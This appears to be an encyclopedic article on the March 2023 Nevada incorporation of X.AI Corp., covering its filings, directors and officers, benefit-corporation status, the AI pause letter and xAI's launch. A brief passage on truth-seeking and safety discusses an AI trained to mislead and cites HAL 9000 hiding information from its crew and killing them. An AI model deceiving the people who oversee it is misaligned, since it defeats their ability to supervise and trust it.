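# The founding of X.AI Corp. in Nevada in March 2023 and its first directors and officers

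## Musk's companies in early 2023 and how a Nevada corporation is formed

X.AI Corp. is the Nevada corporation behind xAI, the artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk announced in July 2023. It was incorporated on 9 March 2023, about five weeks before the press noticed it. Musk merged the business into his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026 (Lazarus, 2026, *Meet the SpaceX insiders Elon Musk trusts*). Accounts of the founding disagree on whether Jared Birchall, who manages Musk's money, sat on the first board, and on whether the company began as a benefit corporation, a for-profit corporation whose articles also commit it to a public benefit. Answering either question depends on what Nevada requires a new corporation to file and how much such a filing can reveal.

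### Musk and Birchall

In early 2023 Musk was chief executive of the electric car maker Tesla and of SpaceX, which he founded in 2002. He had also owned the social network Twitter since October 2022. Reuters' *Funding obscured*, published when he agreed to the $44 billion purchase in April 2022, described it as the largest acquisition ever by one person. In 2023 he merged Twitter into a new Nevada company, X Corp.

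Musk co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He later sued it for moving away from its nonprofit origins. When the case went to trial in April 2026, OpenAI said he had sued out of jealousy and regret at leaving in 2018, according to SarkariForms' *Musk accuses OpenAI lawyer of trying to 'trick' him in combative testimony*. It also argued that he wanted to strengthen xAI, which, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*, he had launched as a competitor.

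Birchall is a former banker who worked at Goldman Sachs, Merrill and, from 2010, Morgan Stanley, where he helped arrange large bank loans for Musk when Musk was short of cash. In 2016 Musk hired him to set up and run Excession, his family office (a private firm that manages one family's wealth). By April 2022, according to *Funding obscured*, Birchall was also chief executive of Neuralink, Musk's brain chip firm, and a director of The Boring Company, which digs tunnels. He dealt with the banks that lent money for the Twitter purchase as well.

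Neuralink's early filings listed Birchall as chief executive, chief financial officer and president, but he took no part in its daily operations and was named for legal convenience. His name on a Musk company's filings therefore shows who handled the formalities, but may reveal little about who runs the business.

### From articles to corporation

Ordinary business corporations in Nevada come under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78*, the part of the state's statutes on private corporations. One or more people start the process by signing articles of incorporation and filing them with the Secretary of State, the office that keeps the company register. The law calls these signers incorporators. The articles must give:

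- the name of the corporation;
- its registered agent, the person or firm in Nevada that accepts legal papers for it;
- the number of shares the corporation may issue, with the classes of shares if there are several;
- the names and addresses of the first board of directors;
- the name and address of each incorporator.

A business address will do for directors and incorporators, so the articles need not give away where anyone lives.

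Most filers use the state's own form. The 12 December 2022 revision of the Nevada Secretary of State's *Instructions for Formation* was probably current when X.AI Corp. was formed three months later. It follows the statute closely and adds a declaration by the incorporator, under penalty of perjury, that the contents are correct to the best of their knowledge.

The corporation exists from the date of filing and can then make contracts, sue and hold property in its own name. Under the same section of the statute, filing the articles does not by itself amount to starting business. X.AI Corp. therefore came into legal existence on 9 March 2023, but work on artificial intelligence under that name could have begun earlier or later.

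### The initial list

The articles name the directors but have no place for the officers, who appear on a second document, the initial list. This list must give the names, titles and addresses of all the directors and of the president, secretary and treasurer, or their equivalents. An officer, or someone else the corporation has specifically authorized, signs the list and certifies that it is "true, complete and accurate".

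The list is due when the corporation files its articles. The statute lets the Secretary of State allow a different date, but the 2022 form requires, in capitals, that an initial list accompany it. Justia's *How to Incorporate a Business Under Nevada Law* gives the same rule and adds that the list is combined with an application for a state business licence, which costs $500. The corporation then files a new list every year by the end of its anniversary month. For a corporation formed on 9 March 2023, the next list would ordinarily be due on 31 March 2024. The section sets no separate deadline for reporting a change of director between lists, so each list shows only who held office when it was filed.

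Any natural person may hold two or more offices in a Nevada corporation, and its board needs only one member. One person can therefore be president, secretary, treasurer and sole director.

The form has a separate space for each post. A secretary is an officer, and one who also sat on the board should be listed again under the heading for directors. Because the law requires the list to name every director, a person's absence from that heading is evidence that they were not on the board at the time, unless the list was wrong.

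The current wording of these rules can be relied on for 2023, because the Nevada Legislature last amended the section on the contents of the articles in 2007 and the section on the initial list in 2017.

### Who is who, and who owns the company

News reports often run the various roles together. Nevada law keeps them apart:

| Role | What the person does | Who can do it | Where the name appears |
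|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporator | Signs and files the articles | One or more persons | Articles |
| Registered agent | Accepts lawsuits and official notices at a Nevada street address | A person or firm in Nevada, which may serve many companies | Articles |
| Director | Sits on the board, which has full control over the corporation's affairs | Any natural person aged 18 or over | Articles and initial list |
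| Officer | Holds a post such as president, secretary or treasurer, with powers that the bylaws or the board set | Any natural person | Initial list |
| Shareholder | Owns part of the corporation | A person or another entity | The corporation's own records |

The last row shows why a filing can name a director without identifying the owner. Neither the articles nor the initial list has to identify the shareholders. Directors need not be shareholders unless the articles require it, and under the statute, signing the articles or being named in them as a director does not by itself make someone a shareholder.

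A corporation whose shares do not trade publicly must keep a current list of its owners of record, either at its principal office in Nevada or with a custodian. The Secretary of State can demand a copy when a law enforcement agency asks for one in a criminal investigation, but a journalist cannot. Shareholders can inspect the stock ledger, the company's register of its shares, but under the current text of the law only if they have been on it for at least six months or if they hold, or act for holders of, at least 5 percent of the shares. The ledger may not show who benefits from the shares, because the holder of record could be a trust or a holding company, and the corporation has no duty to list the person behind it.

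Suppose a wealthy founder puts up all the money for a new company and takes every share. A lawyer signs the articles, and an assistant agrees to serve as sole director and fill all three offices. The public register will list the lawyer and the assistant but not the founder, and this arrangement can be legal.

Each list comes with a declaration that no one was named on it with the fraudulent intent of concealing a person who exercises a director's or officer's authority "in furtherance of any unlawful conduct". This narrow rule against front men does not cover an owner who merely prefers privacy. The section also provides that voting control alone does not mean a shareholder controls the daily operations.

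Anyone can look up a corporation's officers on the state's business search page, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's answers to common questions.

### Authorised shares

The articles give the maximum number of shares that the corporation may issue. This number is easily mistaken for a measure of the company's size, but the corporation may have issued no shares on the day of filing. The statute provides for this situation by letting an incorporator or a director sign a correction to a filing when the corporation has issued no stock.

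A company could authorise 100 million shares, issue 1,000 of them to its founder and hold the rest back for employees and investors. The founder would then own the whole company while holding 0.001 percent of the authorised shares. The articles also do not show what the company is worth. They include the par value of the shares, if there is one, but the founders choose this nominal amount, and it can be far below what an investor would pay.

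Nevada's fee for the annual list rises with the amount represented by a company's authorised shares, from $150 to a maximum of $11,125. A company raises money from those shares only by selling them, and evidence of sales has to come from other records, such as the notices of private share sales that companies file with the federal Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Benefit corporations

A Nevada corporation can take on a public purpose without becoming a charity by being a benefit corporation under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B*, which dates from 2013. A benefit corporation is still a for-profit company with shareholders, but it must also pursue "general public benefit", meaning a material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole, as measured against an independent body's standard. It may also pursue specific benefits, such as improving human health or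 advancing knowledge.

To be a benefit corporation, a company must say in its articles that it is one and identify any specific benefit it has adopted. On the 2022 form, the incorporator ticks a "Yes" box and then fills in the purpose, a field that most other corporations can leave blank. The form is slightly stricter than the statute, which makes specific benefits optional. A founder's statements about serving humanity or a mission statement on a website do not affect the status.

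An existing corporation can become a benefit corporation by amending its articles. The amendment needs at least two-thirds of the votes in each class of shares, including shares that normally carry no vote. Shareholders who object can require the company to buy them out at market value. Dropping the status takes the same two-thirds vote and another amendment to delete the benefit corporation statement. The threshold protects minority investors when different people hold different classes of shares, but a sole shareholder can decide alone. Because each amendment is filed with the state, a change of status made this way should leave a dated public record.

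While a company is a benefit corporation, its directors must consider how their decisions affect shareholders, employees, customers, the community and the environment, as well as the company's ability to achieve its public benefit. Directors of ordinary Nevada corporations are allowed to consider most of these things but don't have to. Directors of a benefit corporation need not put any one interest first unless the corporation has declared that it gives priority to a specific benefit in its articles.

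The corporation must also send its shareholders an annual benefit report, normally within 120 days of the end of its financial year. The report describes what the company did for the public benefit and what hindered it, and assesses its social and environmental performance against the independent standard. The board must add an opinion on whether the company failed in any material respect to pursue its purpose. The report does not need an outside audit. If the company has a website, it must post the reports there, though it may leave out directors' pay and any financial or proprietary information.

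These duties can be enforced in court only by the corporation, a director, a shareholder with at least 2 percent of a class of shares, or owners of at least 5 percent of a parent company, unless the articles or bylaws extend the right to others. Members of the public, whom the arrangement is meant to serve, cannot sue in their own right. The corporation does not have to pay damages for failing to create the benefit, but the court may award a successful claimant legal costs if the failure was unjustified. In a company that one person controls, with no other large shareholders, enforcement rests largely with that person and the directors.

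### Why Nevada has a name for protecting directors

Large American companies have traditionally incorporated in Delaware. Terms.law's *Nevada Corporation Formation Guide* compares the two states and lists stronger protection for directors and officers and lower taxes among Nevada's advantages.

The liability rule in chapter 78 provides this protection. The law presumes that directors and officers act in good faith, on an informed basis and with a view to the corporation's interests. To win damages from one of them personally, a claimant must overcome that presumption and prove a breach of duty that involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law, so carelessness alone is not enough. This is the default rule, and a corporation can set a stricter standard in its articles. Under a 2017 provision, court decisions from other states must not displace the plain meaning of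 Nevada's rules, which limits the influence of Delaware's large body of case law. The Nevada Legislature amended the liability section again in 2025, so its wording in March 2023 may have differed in detail.

The same presumption applies to directors of benefit corporations, and they are not liable for money damages if the company fails to deliver the public benefit stated in its articles.

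## What the filings listed, and whether Birchall was a director

When reporters found X.AI Corp. in Nevada's business register on 14 April 2023, the register held two documents for the company: for-profit articles of incorporation and an initial list of directors and officers, both dated 9 March 2023. SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a page from the state's online business portal saved at 6:27 that evening, gives their filing numbers, which end in 6144 and 6146. Numbers this close suggest that the company submitted the documents together, as the state's form required.

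The page also has a short entry for the company itself:

| Field | Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Entity type | Domestic Corporation (78) | A Nevada corporation under chapter 78 of the state's statutes |
| Entity status | Active | The registration is in force |
| Formation date | 9 March 2023 | The company's legal existence began that day |
| Termination date | Perpetual | The company has no fixed end date |
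| Annual report due | 31 March 2024 | Deadline for the next list of directors and officers |

A company with no staff and no product can be "active" in this sense, so the entry is no evidence that work had begun.

The page is an index of filings and contains no names. Neither the articles nor the initial list seems to be freely available online, so information about the first director and officers comes from journalists who reported what the list contained.

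### What reporters found

The press noticed the company 36 days after it was formed. IndustryWeek's *Elon Musk Forms X.AI Artificial Intelligence Company* (2023) reported that the documents had surfaced that Friday, 14 April, and listed Musk as director. Fox Business' *Elon Musk launches new artificial intelligence company, X.AI* reported that Musk was the sole director and Birchall the secretary, that the company had authorised 100 million shares, and that it was registered in Las Vegas.

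Fox Business described Musk as the "sole" director on the list, which rules out a second listed director whom the reporter didn't mention.

Nevada also requires the list to name a president and a treasurer, but Fox Business mentions neither. Musk or Birchall may have held those posts too, since one person can hold several.

The articles of incorporation allowed the company to issue up to 100 million shares, but that limit doesn't show that anyone had bought a share by March 2023. Fox Business wrote that the company had "authorized the sale" of 100 million shares, which could give the impression that a large sale was under way.

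The Las Vegas registration is weak evidence of where anyone worked, because every Nevada corporation needs an agent with a street address in the state. A federal filing from December 2024 lists the company's business address as 1450 Page Mill Road in Palo Alto, California.

### Birchall's post

Some accounts nevertheless call Birchall a director of X.AI Corp. This could have started in at least two ways. The Wall Street Journal, in its coverage of the company, called him "the director of Mr. Musk's family office". That refers to his job at Excession, not to a seat on X.AI Corp.'s board, but a writer shortening the description could easily have called him a director of the new company.

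A second possible origin is a November 2023 guide to xAI's staff, in which Fortune (2023) listed Musk as "Director" and Birchall as "Secretary" under the heading "Board of Directors". The heading implies that both men sat on the board, but the titles match what Fox Business had reported in April. Fortune probably took the names from the state's records and put them under one heading. If Birchall had also been a director, the list should have named him a second time in that role.

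Better evidence comes from the Form D that X.AI Corp. filed on 5 December 2023. A company sends this notice to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) when it sells shares privately. It must name its executive officers and directors on the form and tick a separate box for each role a person holds. According to CoinDesk (2023), the form listed Musk as an executive officer and director, and Birchall as an executive.

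The April press reports all rely on one initial list, so any error in it would have appeared in all of them. The Form D, filed separately with a federal agency nine months later, divides the roles in the same way. On this evidence, Birchall was an officer of X.AI Corp. in 2023 but not a director.

Birchall could have joined the board after March 2023 and left before December without appearing as a director on either document, though nothing suggests that he did. He could also have joined after December. The annual lists that the company had to file from March 2024 would show whether he did, but they don't seem to be freely available online either. Either way, Musk was the only director listed at the founding.

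Birchall managed Musk's money, so he may have had more influence at X.AI than the title of secretary implies. His title at Neuralink was also a poor guide to his role, since he was chief executive but did less to run the company than that title implies.

### The share sales of 2023 and 2024

The Form D of December 2023 is also early evidence that people other than Musk were buying into the company. It gave these figures, according to CoinDesk:

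- a planned total of $1 billion in shares;
- $134.7 million already sold;
- $865.3 million still to be sold;
- a minimum of $2 million from any outside investor.

Four investors had bought the shares sold so far, The Decoder reported in *Elon Musk-backed AI startup X.AI files for $1 billion equity offering*. The form did not name them, according to Wagner's *Elon Musk seeks to raise $1 billion for xAI* (2023).

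News reports mostly described xAI as seeking $1 billion. The next day Musk posted that xAI was not currently raising money, according to an update in *Elon Musk's xAI files with the SEC to raise $1 billion* (Chandler, 2023). The post seems to contradict the form, but The Decoder quoted a passage that may explain the difference, in which the company stated that it had "a binding and enforceable agreement" to sell all the remaining shares. If buyers had already committed to the full amount, xAI could have stopped looking for investors before receiving most of the money. The Decoder took the passage as a sign that the company might already have raised everything it wanted.

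X.AI Corp. filed another Form D exactly a year later. SEC's *Form D* (2024), the agency's index page for that filing, shows that the company was still a Nevada corporation with a financial year ending on 31 December. It also shows that the company relied on rule 506(b), which lets a company raise an unlimited sum without registering the shares if it does not advertise them to the general public.

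Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Wraps Up $6 Billion in Funding in Latest Round* (2024) reported that 97 investors had put in $6 billion, with stakes as small as $77,593. The company again left out the investors' names and gave no valuation or revenue, so neither form shows who owned X.AI Corp. or how much of it Musk held.

### When the company became a benefit corporation

The saved page from April 2023 labels the articles "For-Profit" and the company a "Domestic Corporation (78)". These labels fit an ordinary business corporation and a benefit corporation equally well, so they do not show which kind X.AI Corp. was when it was founded. Benefit corporations also come under chapter 78, and Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, quotes the Secretary of State's description of them as "for-profit entities that consider the society and environment". A ticked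 box and a statement of purpose in the articles distinguish the two kinds, but the index page does not reproduce them.

Published accounts give three different starting points for the status:

| Account | When X.AI Corp. became a benefit corporation |
|---|---|
| CNBC, August 2025 | At its incorporation in March 2023 |
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), August 2025 | By an amendment in April 2023 |
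| The Information, December 2023 | In or before a filing of late November 2023 |

CNBC's version was repeated most widely. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarises the CNBC story, says that Musk started xAI in 2023 and incorporated it as a public benefit corporation, Delaware's term for a similar kind of company. TipRanks' *Elon Musk’s xAI Secretly Changed Its Public Benefit Corporation Status* also says he launched it as one.

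According to LASST, a legal advocacy group cited in Future of Life Institute (2026), the company registered as a standard for-profit in March 2023 and amended its charter in April to become a benefit corporation. The saved page shows two filings and no amendment as of the evening of Friday 14 April. If the page was up to date, the company must have filed the change in the second half of the month, after the press had already found the company.

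The Information first reported the benefit status in December 2023, citing a filing the company had made with Nevada in late November. The article's headline described xAI as incorporating as a benefit corporation, although the company was already more than eight months old.

The April and November dates can both be right. X.AI Corp. was selling shares to outside investors at the end of 2023, and companies often rewrite their articles at that point, for instance to create a new class of shares. Rewritten articles would have repeated the benefit clause from April, and a reporter who saw only the later document could have thought the benefit status was new. This is a guess about the November filing, but it doesn't assume that anyone misread a document.

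CNBC's version is harder to reconcile with the others, because a company that ticked the benefit box on 9 March would not have needed to adopt the status again in April. CNBC's "incorporated as" is probably shorthand for a status the company adopted soon after it was formed. LASST's sequence is the most specific of the three and agrees with the saved page, so X.AI Corp. most likely began as an ordinary corporation and became a benefit corporation some weeks later. The articles of 9 March would settle the question.

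If LASST is right, xAI was already a benefit corporation when it launched publicly in July 2023, but it was not if the change came only in November.

### What the status committed it to

The Decoder reported that the company's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact" on society and the environment as a whole. This wording closely follows the statute's definition of general public benefit and contains nothing about artificial intelligence or safety.

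The July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index gave a different registered purpose, "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". The institute may have mistaken a mission statement for the charter. The index's later edition replaced that purpose with the statutory wording.

Coverage at the time made the commitment sound stricter than it was. The company assesses its own compliance, although The Decoder wrote that Nevada law required an outsider to do so every year. Chapter 78B does not include Nevada's attorney general among those who can sue to enforce the purpose. The July 2025 index was therefore wrong to state that the attorney general could sue a benefit corporation that drifted from its mission.

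The Information and The Decoder also compared the new structure with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The comparison fits Anthropic, a Delaware public benefit corporation. But in 2023 a nonprofit controlled OpenAI's capped-profit company, and OpenAI's for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation only in October 2025.

### How it lost the status

X.AI Corp. amended its charter again in May 2024 and stopped being a benefit corporation. It had dropped the status by 9 May, according to TipRanks, and did not restore it when it merged with X in March 2025. It had been a benefit corporation for about a year if it adopted the status in April 2023, or less than six months if it did so in late November.

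The amendment needed a shareholder vote, and the company had sold shares to outside investors by then, so at least some of them probably knew about it. The public did not know, although the amendment was on file with the state. More than a year later, the July 2025 index still listed xAI as a benefit corporation. CNBC and LASST both published the news on 25 August 2025.

CNBC found no benefit reports from the company. If xAI's financial year already ended on 31 December in 2023, its first report was due by 29 April 2024 under the usual 120-day limit. The company gave up its benefit corporation status no more than ten days after that date. The timing could be a coincidence. The company could also have sent shareholders a report without posting it on the website, though that would have broken the posting rule.

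LASST also complained about how X.AI Corp. described itself in court. According to the Future of Life Institute, which relies on LASST for this, the company called itself a "Nevada benefit corporation" when it joined Musk's litigation with OpenAI in November 2024. The description was already six months out of date, and Musk's lawyer was still using it in May 2025. It is unknown whether this was careless or deliberate, but the company could easily have checked its own charter.

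The contradiction was awkward because Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its founding commitment to the public, and his own AI company had dropped a much weaker one without announcing it. In Musk's defence, a benefit corporation is still a business with shareholders, and giving up that status is a smaller step than turning a charity into a company. The public also lost little in practice beyond the prospect of annual reports, since outsiders never had a right to enforce the company's public-benefit purpose.

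Musk does not appear to have answered LASST directly. At the 2026 trial, OpenAI's lawyer asked him whether running an AI company for profit was a safety risk. Musk replied that it "creates some safety risk" and agreed that this applied to xAI, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reported. He added that he did not oppose for-profit AI companies and objected only to turning a nonprofit into one.

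After two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The outcome did not depend on xAI's status.

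## What Musk and the company said, from March to the July 2023 launch

Within three weeks of forming X.AI Corp., and before the press had noticed the company, Musk signed a public call for AI companies to slow down.

### The pause letter

The open letter asked AI developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4, then its most advanced model, on 14 March 2023. The signatories argued that such systems could pose "profound risks to society and humanity" and that regulators and developers should use the pause to make them safe.

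The letter was dated 22 March, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The press reported Musk's signature on 29 March, in articles including Perrigo's *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes* (2023). X.AI Corp. was 13 days old when the letter was dated and 20 days old when the press reported his signature.

Two years later, OpenAI (2025) used this timing against Musk in its counterclaims to his lawsuit. It alleged that he had "quietly" created a competitor and then "noisily supported" a moratorium that would have stalled OpenAI while everyone else, especially Musk, caught up.

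OpenAI was probably right about the effect, because a company with no model could have worked through the six months without coming near the limit. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of xAI*, xAI finished its first internal model, Grok-0, on 18 August 2023. On standard tests it only approached Meta's LLaMA 2, which was well behind GPT-4. A pause from late March to late September would therefore not have delayed anything xAI is known to have trained in that period.

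It is much harder to establish whether Musk signed for that reason. The pause would have helped every developer trailing OpenAI, and he was not the only signatory with a commercial interest. Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories, among them Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Reuters reported that the Musk Foundation was also a major donor to the letter's publisher, the Future of Life Institute. The donations could reflect a real interest in AI safety, but they also gave Musk a closer connection to the campaign than most signatories had.

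Musk testified about the timing in 2026. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, The Verge's running coverage of the trial, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked why he had not disclosed the new company when he signed the letter. Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter" and that hundreds of others had signed it. His answer is a fair reason to think the letter could not have forced OpenAI to stop, but it doesn't explain why he didn't tell readers that he had just registered his own AI company.

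The signing came after the incorporation of X.AI Corp., not shortly before it, as Robertson (2026) wrote in an account of the exchange. The letter uses GPT-4 as its threshold, and OpenAI released that model five days after the incorporation.

### April and May

The first reports of what Musk was building concerned Twitter. IndustryWeek, citing Insider, reported that he had bought thousands of processors and hired engineers for an AI project there while cutting staff in the rest of the company. Developers train large AI models on graphics processors, chips that can do many calculations at once, and in 2023 these were expensive and in short supply. McBride (2023) wrote in July that the Financial Times had also reported in April that Musk was talking to investors about an AI venture and had obtained processors from Nvidia, the main maker of such chips.

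These reports are better evidence of activity than the state filings. But Insider reported that the processors and engineers were at Twitter, so its account doesn't show that X.AI Corp. owned equipment or employed anyone in April.

On 17 April, three days after reporters found the registration, Fox News broadcast an interview in which Musk told Tucker Carlson that he was going to start "TruthGPT". He described it as an AI that would seek the truth as far as possible and try to understand the nature of the universe. He argued that such an AI would be unlikely to wipe out humanity, because people are an interesting part of the universe. He spoke of the project as still to come, though X.AI Corp. was already 39 days old. TruthGPT never became the name of the company or a product, and xAI's first chatbot, unveiled in November, was called Grok. But the idea behind the name reappeared almost word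 for word in July.

OpenAI alleged in its counterclaims that Musk's personal lawyer demanded confidential internal documents during the same weeks. According to OpenAI, the lawyer said Musk was concerned, as a former donor and director, about Microsoft's influence, and never disclosed that Musk was building a competitor "in secret". About two weeks after getting access, Musk criticised OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft on national television.

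That interview took place in mid-May, so he must have received the documents around the start of the month. By then the press had been reporting on X.AI Corp. for about two weeks. Anyone at OpenAI who followed the news could have known that the company existed, though Musk may well have kept quiet about his plans in those exchanges. The counterclaims are also unreliable on at least one point of company law. In April 2025 they still described X.AI Corp. as a public benefit corporation, 11 months after it had given up the equivalent Nevada status.

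### The launch page

Musk announced the company on 12 July 2023, 125 days after its incorporation. A short website went up the same day. It opened by announcing "the formation of xAI", without mentioning March or Nevada, and gave the company's goal as "to understand the true nature of the universe". Semafor noted that the site did not specify any research plans or products.

Musk filed the paperwork in March and reporters found it in April, but Semafor also wrote, citing The Wall Street Journal, that he had filed it in April.

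The site listed eleven men alongside Musk, who was to lead the team:

- Igor Babuschkin, Manuel Kroiss and Toby Pohlen had worked at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London.
- Yuhuai (Tony) Wu, Christian Szegedy and Zihang Dai came from Google's other research groups.
- Jimmy Ba and Guodong Zhang had been at the University of Toronto.
- Greg Yang came from Microsoft Research, Kyle Kosic from OpenAI and Ross Nordeen from Tesla.

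In its launch text, xAI (2023) credited its team collectively with some of the most widely used methods in the field, including the Adam optimizer, which adjusts a model's internal settings as it learns. It also credited the team with discovering adversarial examples, inputs with small changes that cause a model to give a wrong answer. The company wrote that team members had "worked on and led" the development of several well-known systems, including GPT-4. Large teams built most of these systems, and the text doesn't specify who led what. Still, the list shows that Musk had recruited people with serious research records. xAI was also advertising its team's work on GPT-4, the model that the pause letter had set as a limit four months earlier.

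The company named one adviser, Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Hendrycks posted that day that he was "excited to help advise on AI safety", as Dazed (2023) reported. Such an adviser has no vote on the board, and the launch page gave him no power to stop a project.

Under the heading "Relation to X Corp", the company described itself as "a separate company from X Corp" that would work closely with X, Tesla and other companies. The state register also listed X.AI Corp. and X Corp. as two corporations. Separate corporations can still share an owner, staff or equipment, but the company didn't say whether these two did. It also didn't give its full legal name or identify its shareholders or directors. It didn't mention being a benefit corporation, although it probably was one by July and could have claimed credit for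 a public purpose here.

Musk pointed out that the date of the announcement added up to 42: 7 for July, plus 12, plus 23 for the year. In Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, a computer calculates that 42 is the answer to the ultimate question of life, the universe and everything. The reference suited a company that had set out to understand the universe. The date of incorporation, however, adds up to 35. Musk may have chosen 12 July for its sum or noticed the sum afterwards, but in either case it isn't evidence of when the company began.

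### Truth-seeking and safety

Musk explained his reasoning in two audio events on Twitter. In the first, on the evening of the launch, he set out a plan for a "safer" AI, according to Startups Magazine's *Elon Musk launches AI startup, xAI*. He wanted to make the system as curious as possible instead of programming moral rules into it. He argued that a curious AI would side with humanity because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them.

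Dazed objected that humans are intensely curious about nature and have still destroyed rainforests and wiped out species. This is a good objection, because a scientist who finds an animal fascinating may still dissect it. Curiosity might give an AI a reason to keep some people alive, but it does not give it a reason to treat them well.

At the second event, on Friday 14 July, the team took questions, as the company had advertised on its website. Musk put more weight on honesty this time. He wanted a "maximally truth-seeking" AI and thought it "incredibly dangerous" to train one to be politically correct, because this would teach it to mislead. His example was HAL 9000, the ship's computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which is ordered to hide the mission's purpose from the crew and ends up killing most of them. He also wanted xAI's models to be better at mathematical reasoning than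 existing ones.

This argument is stronger than the one about curiosity, because people can supervise an AI more easily if it honestly reports what it knows and intends. But an AI can have accurate beliefs and still deceive people, or pursue harmful aims openly. Musk's slogan covers two different tasks, training a system to find the truth and training it to tell the truth.

A listener's notes in the forum thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*, which appear to come from the Friday session, record Musk's views on regulation. He thought rules should start with insight into the technology, and that governments should adopt those that all or most parties accept. He would accept a slight slowdown for the sake of safety, but not a long delay. He also expected artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, to arrive in 2029, give or take a year. By July, when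 he had a team to run, he was asking for much less than the six-month halt he had sought in March for everyone at the frontier.

None of these remarks bound the company, and none of these ideas appeared in the purpose that it registered in Nevada.

### Founders, directors and officers

Musk's is the only name on both the launch page and the state's initial list. Birchall, the secretary on the list, was not named as part of the public team, and none of the eleven researchers appeared in the reports of the filing. McBride gave both sets of names on the day of the launch without treating them as a contradiction.

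A founder of xAI was not necessarily a director or officer of X.AI Corp. "Founder" is a customary title in the technology business, and Nevada's forms have no field for it. People usually earn it by joining early and building the first product, and they often receive shares. A researcher could therefore be a founder of xAI without having any legal authority over X.AI Corp., and Birchall could be an officer of the corporation without working on the research.

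The researchers may also have joined after xAI was incorporated. OpenAI alleged that Musk spent the months between the incorporation and the announcement recruiting them with the promise of a rival to OpenAI. If so, he was still assembling the team in March 2023, when he and eleven researchers are commonly said to have founded xAI.

### Why Musk chose a business

Musk testified for more than seven hours over three days at the 2026 trial, according to Reuters' *Key Takeaways from Musk's OpenAI Trial Testimony* (2026). xAI came up mostly as evidence about his motives. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), Savitt's questions implied that Musk worried more about safety whenever someone else was in charge. Fortune (2026) reported that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told Musk's lawyers that their client was creating a company "in the exact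 same space" despite the risks of AI. She said this while barring both sides from arguing about the dangers of AI, so it was not a finding about why he founded xAI.

OpenAI's side also asked why Musk had not made xAI a charity. In the exchange Robertson reported, Musk agreed that a company could be for-profit and socially beneficial. Savitt then pointed out that Musk had not started a nonprofit since OpenAI, though he could afford to. Musk answered that he thought he had started one with OpenAI, "but they stole the charity".

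His grievance may have put him off trying again, but he had preferred a company since before the dispute. OpenAI quoted him as saying in 2015 that it would "probably be better" to have a standard corporation with a nonprofit beside it. Two years later, according to the same filing, he demanded a majority stake and initial control of a planned for-profit arm of OpenAI, and had Birchall register a Delaware public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. His co-founders refused. OpenAI selected these episodes to damage him, but the 2017 registration is a specific, dated act that closely resembles the Nevada incorporation of March 2023. Birchall's name again appeared in the paperwork, and this time Musk had no co-founders on the board who could refuse him.

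## How X.AI Corp. was tied to X Corp., Tesla and SpaceX

On 9 March 2023, Nevada registered both X.AI Corp. and X Corp., which took over Twitter within weeks. The shared date is the earliest documented link between Musk's AI business and his social network. Reporters found X Corp. before they found X.AI Corp.

### X Corp. and X Holdings Corp.

X Corp.'s merger with Twitter was submitted to Nevada on 15 March, according to Bloomberg News' *Twitter Becomes X Corp as Musk Advances ‘Everything App’ Hopes* (2023). The public learned of it from a court paper dated 4 April, in a California case that the activist Laura Loomer had brought against Twitter and its former chief executive Jack Dorsey. The paper stated that Twitter "no longer exists". Slate reported the merger first, and Bloomberg News followed on 11 April, three days before the press reported on X.AI Corp.

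The merger also moved Twitter's legal home from Delaware to Nevada, giving its directors and officers the same protection against lawsuits as X.AI Corp.'s.

Musk was president of both X Corp. and its parent, X Holdings Corp. Bloomberg News did not name the directors of either company, so it is unclear who sat on the two boards in March 2023. X Corp.'s later California filing, the *Statement of Information* (2023), lists Musk as chief executive, chief financial officer and secretary, but has no section for directors.

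X Corp. filed that statement on 19 July 2023, six weeks after Linda Yaccarino had taken over from Musk as chief executive. Whoever completed the form may have used old information, or Musk may have kept the legal post while Yaccarino had the public title. Either way, the mismatch is a reason for some caution about X.AI Corp.'s initial list too, since a signed official filing can differ from what a company tells the public about who runs it.

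X Holdings Corp. also dates from March 2023, possibly 9 March, though Bloomberg News did not give the day. Musk had set up three Delaware companies with variations on the name "X Holdings" in April 2022 for his Twitter bid. Anyone who dates X Holdings Corp. to 2022 has probably confused it with one of them. X Holdings Corp., a Nevada company, had an authorised capital of $2 million. Like X.AI Corp.'s 100 million authorised shares, this was a limit on the stock it could issue, not money it held.

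X Holdings Corp. owned X Corp. but not X.AI Corp. Musk ran X Holdings Corp. and X Corp. and was the only listed director of X.AI Corp., but no public record from the time shows that either X Corp. or X.AI Corp. owned shares in the other. Banks had lent billions for the Twitter purchase, and if the borrower had failed to repay them, they could not normally have seized X.AI Corp.'s property just because Musk controlled both companies. On this evidence, xAI was legally separate from X Corp., as it said at its launch.

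### Shares, chips and customers

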